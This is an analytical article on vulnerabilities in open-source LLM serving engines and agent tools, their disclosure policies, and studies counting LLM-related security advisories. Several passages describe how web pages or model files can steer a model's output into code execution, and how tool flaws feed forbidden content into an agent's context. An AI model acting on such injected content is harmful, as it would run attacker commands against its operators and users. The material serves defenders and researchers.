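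Leaving the code out of an advisory would slow some attackers, but not for long when the software is open source, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what the fix changed. A capable model can make that comparison about as easily as it can read an advisory. Vague advisories also harm operators, as the Ray record showed.

Operators need to know which versions and features are affected, what access an attacker needs, what effect the attack has, and how to fix the flaw or work around it. Developers of similar engines also benefit from knowing the cause, as the ShadowMQ series shows, but they rarely need sample code on the day of disclosure. Wiz withheld the last steps of its Triton attack even though NVIDIA had already released a fix, whereas Orca published much more detail about SGLang flaws that had no fix.

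### CVEs before fixes

Outsiders can also obtain a CVE before maintainers finish or even start a fix. CERT/CC assigned the SGLang CVE numbers itself, which its policy allows when no affected vendor has the authority to assign its own. VulDB also assigns numbers for many smaller flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026) describes a minor denial of service in SGLang's cache, with a public exploit and a fix awaiting acceptance. VulDB's CVE came out in June, and the record still described the fix as awaiting acceptance after an update on 28 October. OSV uses nearly the same wording for the SGLang adapter crash that GRIEF found.

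A CVE published before a fix lets scanners flag the flaw, so operators can restrict access while they wait. It also prevents a project from keeping the flaw out of the public record by ignoring it. But operators can do little beyond restricting access until a fixed version is released. Red Hat, for example, advises operators to limit who may connect to vLLM because of its starvation flaw.

Early records are also more likely to be wrong, because the people who know the code best may not have checked them. VulDB first recommended a patch for vLLM's CVE-2026-7141 that it later said did not fix the problem. CERT/CC has better safeguards against such errors. It gives vendors that can assign their own CVEs the first chance to do so, and it publishes a vendor's statement even when it disagrees with it, though it had no statement to publish in the SGLang cases.

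An early CVE therefore makes sense when maintainers haven't responded or an exploit is already public. If maintainers are reviewing a fix and no exploit is public, waiting a few weeks would give operators a more useful record, because it could list the fixed version.

### The load from AI-found flaws

AI has made flaws much easier to find, and maintainers have not been able to fix them at the same pace. Anthropic describes how Claude found a bug in the Firefox browser. While three people checked the bug before reporting it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk without checking each one. Mozilla has paid staff who can sort through the reports, but a small project might have to stop other work to do so.

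By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that the projects had patched, about one in eight. Many of the other reports may be recent, and some projects may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, so this share does not measure neglect. The reports average seven or eight per project. If each took a day to check, repair and release, one company's reports would give a project about a week and a half of unplanned work.

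The quality of a report therefore matters more than it used to. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, outside security firms check Claude's findings and notify the maintainers. Anthropic's first Firefox report to Mozilla included a proposed patch that Claude had written and people had checked. A patch saves maintainers some work, but one of them still has to approve it, as Cullen found with SGLang.

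The volume of reports also weakens the case for keeping every flaw private, because each embargo takes coordination. curl's maintainers now want low- and medium-severity flaws reported in public, and vLLM similarly fixes flaws in its lower severity categories in public. Both projects accept some extra risk for users so that they can concentrate on the worst flaws.

### Deadlines and the laboratories' promises

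Fixed deadlines exist because vendors may never fix a flaw if they don't expect it to be made public. CERT/CC also argues that, without an orderly route to publication, frustrated finders often feel they have to publish on their own to force vendors to act. It considers 45 days hard enough for a large organisation to meet and sees no benefit in a shorter limit. It advises finders to consider an extension when a vendor is cooperative and has a reasonable explanation for the delay.

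VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days before disclosure, with no extensions, or seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. VulnCheck also treats any published patch as public disclosure, which is strict but consistent, since attackers can read the patch too. If a project fixed one of VulnCheck's findings in a public pull request, as vLLM does with Moderate flaws, the embargo might therefore end the day the request appeared.

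Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in open-source software, and in closed software it has permission to test. VulnCheck quotes Anthropic's aim to share details after 90 days or after a patch, and argues that the policy contradicts itself. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched its public dashboard, VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. The criticism is fair, because a deadline the finder does not enforce puts little pressure on anyone. But enforcing it would have told attackers about flaws in projects that may have had too many reports to handle. Anthropic now publishes details on the dashboard of findings whose disclosure period has ended.

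OpenAI avoids the problem by setting no deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it reports flaws privately, and a security engineer reviews each automated finding first. Reports normally include the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps to reproduce the flaw. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainers' consent. This gives an overloaded project more time, but users may remain unaware of a flaw for as long as the maintainers prefer. OpenAI does not have to wait to protect its own systems, because its staff check whether the company uses the affected software and alert the teams concerned.

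OpenAI's policy lists several grounds for publishing without consent, including active exploitation, a legal requirement, and maintainers who are unlikely to act, cannot be reached or do not respond. A project that left OpenAI's messages unanswered, as SGLang did with CERT/CC's, could therefore lose the extra time. OpenAI can also pass a report to a body such as CERT/CC or CISA. It reserves the right to deviate from the policy and expects to change it substantially as security testing becomes more automated.

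## What the cases share, and what 295 advisories show

Some of these flaws became public with a patch ready, and others before the maintainers had even replied. They also differ in how the attacker got in and what the operator had to have switched on:

| Flaw | Attacker's way in | What the deployment needed | Effect | Fix | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowMQ | Messages between processes | A ZeroMQ socket within reach | Code execution | Safer format or signed messages; incomplete in some projects | Private reports, then one joint write-up |
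| trust_remote_code bypasses in vLLM | Model files | Someone who loads the attacker's model | Code execution | Three releases, one per path | Advisories with fixes; one flaw has two CVEs |
| vLLM video flaw | Link to a video | A video model | Code execution | New decoder, cleaner error messages | Advisory with a fix |
| Triton chain | Requests | The Python backend | Probably code execution | Triton 25.07 | Finder and vendor published together |
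| llama.cpp RPC server | Messages to the server | The optional server, within reach | Code execution | Build b12658 | Two days after the fix |
| Oversized header in vLLM | HTTP header | A reachable server | Outage | Size limit | Advisory with a fix |
| GRIEF starvation flaw in vLLM | Valid requests | Users who share an engine | Other users' requests stall | Not yet accepted in May 2026 | CVE before a fix |
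| Langflow code checker | Code sent for checking | A reachable server | Code execution | Login | Fix visible in public code 26 days before its release |
| LiteLLM tool previews | Settings for a tool | A key of any level | Commands on the gateway | Administrators only | Advisory with a fix |
| Qwen3-Coder parser in vLLM | Model output | Tool calling with that parser | Code execution | Version 0.10.1.1 | Advisory with a fix |
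| Ray jobs | Jobs sent to the dashboard | A reachable dashboard | Code execution | Optional login, two years later | Vendor disputes the CVE |
| PyNcclPipe port in vLLM | Messages between machines | Old engine, optional feature, second network | Code execution | Port obeys the address setting | Advisory with a fix |
| SGLang's optional services | Messages between machines | One of two features, within reach | Code execution | Version 0.5.10, weeks later | CERT/CC published without a patch |

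Eleven of the 13 rows end with an attacker running code. In most of those, the attacker used a route that the developers had meant for a trusted party, such as an administrator or another machine in the cluster. But the rows cover flaws that drew attention, which are a poor guide to what is common. About half of vLLM's own advisories describe only an outage.

### How the study chose its advisories

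Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) took a broader sample in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They searched the GitHub Advisory Database for advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that contained terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain", "vllm" or "mcp". They found 295 advisories for 133 packages. Most of the packages came from PyPI, the main registry for Python, or npm, its JavaScript counterpart. About 65% of the advisories were rated high or critical.

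The researchers also sorted the packages by hand, because a keyword match can include packages that have little to do with language models. They judged that 84 packages, including vLLM and LiteLLM, would lose their purpose without LLM support, and these accounted for 226 advisories. Another 16, such as the Milvus database, have other uses but often appear in LLM systems, and these accounted for 34. The remaining 33 packages were unrelated, so their 35 advisories, 12% of the 295, were false matches.

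The ten most frequent weakness types in the full set were:

| Weakness | CWE | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | CWE-94 | 24 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | CWE-502 | 22 |
| Command injection | CWE-77 | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | CWE-78 | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (script planted in a web page) | CWE-79 | 19 |
| Path traversal | CWE-22 | 18 |
| Inefficient regular expressions | CWE-1333 | 14 |
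| Allocating resources without limits | CWE-770 | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | CWE-400 | 11 |
| SQL injection | CWE-89 | 11 |

The three resource-exhaustion types have 37 labels in total, and because an advisory can have several labels, they cover at most 37 advisories, or 13% of the set. Outages make up a far larger share of vLLM's advisories, probably because a serving engine does resource-intensive work for untrusted users and most of the 133 packages do not. An operator of a serving engine who relied on the overall figures would underestimate the risk of an outage.

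Two researchers labelled a random 100 of the 260 relevant advisories using the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks from the security non-profit OWASP. They agreed well before discussing their differences (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Supply chain was the most common category, at 44%, followed by excessive agency (giving a model more power than is safe) at 20%, prompt injection at 18%, and disclosure of sensitive information and unbounded consumption at 17% each. Of these advisories, 37 fell into more than one category.

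With a sample of this size, the supply-chain share could be wrong by about eight percentage points in either direction and the other shares by about six, so the sample is too small to rank the four categories between 17% and 20%.

The supply-chain figure is also less informative than it looks. OWASP's definition covers compromised models, data, tools and dependencies, but the researchers applied the label to advisories with 37 different weakness types, including six advisories with missing authentication. Nearly any flaw in a published package is a supply-chain risk to the people who build on it. The overlaps between categories are more useful, because seven advisories combined prompt injection, unsafe handling of the model's output and excessive agency, and that combination can let a malicious web page run a command on the user's machine.

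### Does the sample contain a new type of weakness?

Shifat and colleagues found "no evidence of new implementation-level weakness classes". The counts alone are weak support for this, because whoever files an advisory normally picks a label from an existing list, so a new kind of mistake would probably get the nearest old label or none. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* notes that flaws of undetermined type have ranked first among AI tools in every quarter since the start of 2025, although ordinary software has the same problem. The cases that seem most specific to language models are a better test of the finding.

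Flaws that depend on model output often involve an old mistake, running untrusted text as code. Of the 41 flaws that Ma and colleagues traced to a model's action, 65.9% had one of four injection labels. These flaws are unusual in that the attacker's text reaches the faulty line through the model's output.

Flaws in resources that users share are harder to judge. OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025) classifies the leak from vLLM's shared KV cache through response times as an observable timing discrepancy (CWE-208), which describes the cause well.

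The label also fits the cause in OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) but doesn't indicate the harm. The flaw was an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it and takes on a wrong value. In vLLM before 0.27.0, this could make a GPU read the wrong user's data and return part or all of one user's result to another user in the same batch. An operator sorting advisories by weakness type would find this privacy breach listed with overflows that only crash a program. The flaw's severity score is only 5.3, partly because the raters considered the attack difficult.

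The disputed cache flaw that GRIEF found cannot settle the question, because nobody has established its cause. The strongest challenge comes from GRIEF's other cases, in which every request was valid. Zhao and colleagues describe the way engines handle overlapping requests as a "distinct and undertested vulnerability surface". It does need different tests, but disagreement between parts of a program about shared data is a familiar problem in concurrent software, and one customer starving another of resources is familiar from cloud computing. The finding therefore seems correct for coding mistakes, but it does not extend to the harm, which in these systems can include giving a user a wrong answer or another user's answer.

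### No field for the model's part

GitHub advisories have no field for whether the package is related to a language model, or whether an attacker can reach the flaw through one. Shifat and colleagues consider this a gap in the records. Because of it, they had to examine all 133 packages by hand, and Ma and colleagues had to sort theirs by hand too.

The missing field also matters to operators. The Qwen3-Coder parser and the pickle sockets are both labeled CWE-502. A firewall protects the sockets, but it does not protect the parser from a web page that steers the model. The parser's advisory mentions the model in its description, which a scanner cannot easily filter on, and Semantic Kernel's advisory does not mention the model.

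Without a shared definition, estimates of how often the model is involved vary widely. Shifat and colleagues found prompt injection in 18% of their sample. The 41 flaws of Ma and colleagues are 1.4% of everything they reviewed, but 35% of the 116 flaws they considered related to LLMs. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories for the personal agent OpenClaw by the component at fault. Only 11 (2.3%) concerned material the model reads, and another 77 concerned the filter that decides which commands the agent may run. Because the model writes many of those commands, a count by component understates the model's role.

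Flaws in an agent's tools can also affect the model. Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, tested 52 known flaws in agent tools and their dependencies inside working agents. Of these, 51 had a security effect, and in 32 of those cases the effect appeared in what the model read next. For example, if a file-reading tool has a path traversal flaw, the contents of a forbidden file can enter the conversation and may influence the agent's next action. In 15 cases the effect reached the tool's reply, but the agent program removed or converted it before the model saw it. In the other four it never left the tool. The researchers built inputs to trigger each flaw, so these figures show how far the effects can spread, not how often attacks occur.

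A simple advisory field could record whether model output can trigger a flaw. Maintainers can usually tell, because that depends on their own code. Only the operator can find out whether the effect then reaches a model, because that depends on the agent program around the package.

### Limits of the sample, and counts from 2026

Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss relevant advisories that do not use LLM terms, that their data comes from a single database, and that they could not study unpublished flaws. The database covers several package registries, but llama.cpp and Triton mostly reach users by other means. That may be why no memory error appears in the top ten, although such errors caused some of the most serious cases of 2025 and 2026.

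The total also depends heavily on the definition of an AI-related CVE. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat*, which uses a different keyword list, counts 330 for 2025, up from 168 the year before. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 2,130 for 2025. It includes GPU drivers and other hardware-related software, where memory errors dominate, and puts only 756 of these CVEs in its category for LLM tools.

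Numbers from 2026 are much higher. Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* reports 935 vulnerabilities in the second quarter, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. OpenClaw, a single agent, had 470 advisories in two and a half months, more than the whole 2025 sample.

The mix of weaknesses may be changing too. Costa, in *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, examined 1,352 PyPI advisories from the first half of 2026 for the security company Safety, 347 of which concerned AI tools. Roughly a third of the flaws in these tools were authorization errors, such as missing permission checks. No weakness of that kind made the top ten for 2025.

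One agent framework, PraisonAI, accounted for 120 of the 347 advisories and published 38 of them on a single day. Costa excluded PraisonAI when measuring growth and still found that monthly AI advisories nearly tripled between January and June. The breakdown by type includes it, though, so one thorough audit can change which weaknesses look most common across the field. Costa also found that 20% of the AI advisories had no CVE, compared with 10% of the others, so a scanner that relies only on CVE numbers would miss one in five AI advisories. Safety sells a database that covers advisories without CVEs, but the counts come from public data.

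### Who can attack, and whether a patch is enough

An operator can't learn from these counts who is in a position to attack. Anyone who could connect to the server could use the Langflow checker, Ray's job interface or the oversized header, so blocking outsiders would have stopped them from exploiting any of the three. It would not have stopped a malicious model file or a web page that influences the model's output, because the operator's own staff and users bring those in. In the LiteLLM previews and the GRIEF starvation test, the attacker could be an employee or a paying customer. The operator can revoke that person's key, but only after identifying them.

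Whether a flaw is exposed by default seems to matter most in whether attackers use it. The Langflow checker, the LiteLLM previews and Ray's job interface all have documented attacks, and none required the operator to turn on an unusual feature. Kaspersky reports that an APT group, a skilled intruder often linked to a state, exploited a Langflow flaw in the second quarter of 2026, and calls this one of the first such attacks on AI technology. The Qwen3-Coder parser, the RPC server, the PyNcclPipe port and SGLang's services all depended on optional features, and no comparable reports followed their disclosure. The oversized header is the exception. It worked on a default server but has no known attacks, perhaps because crashing a stranger's server earns an attacker less than stealing keys or GPU time.

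About one in five of the advisories in the 2025 sample had no fix when Shifat and colleagues collected them. Costa found a fixed version for 96% of the advisories in seven heavily reported AI packages, so large, active projects probably have fixes more often than small ones.

Upgrading is enough to fix the oversized-header flaw, and the memory errors if nobody has already exploited them. It is not enough for Ray if the operator leaves the login off, or for a Langflow or LiteLLM server whose credentials an intruder has already copied. Upgrading vLLM removes the faulty Qwen3-Coder parser but does not protect any other program that runs the model's output.
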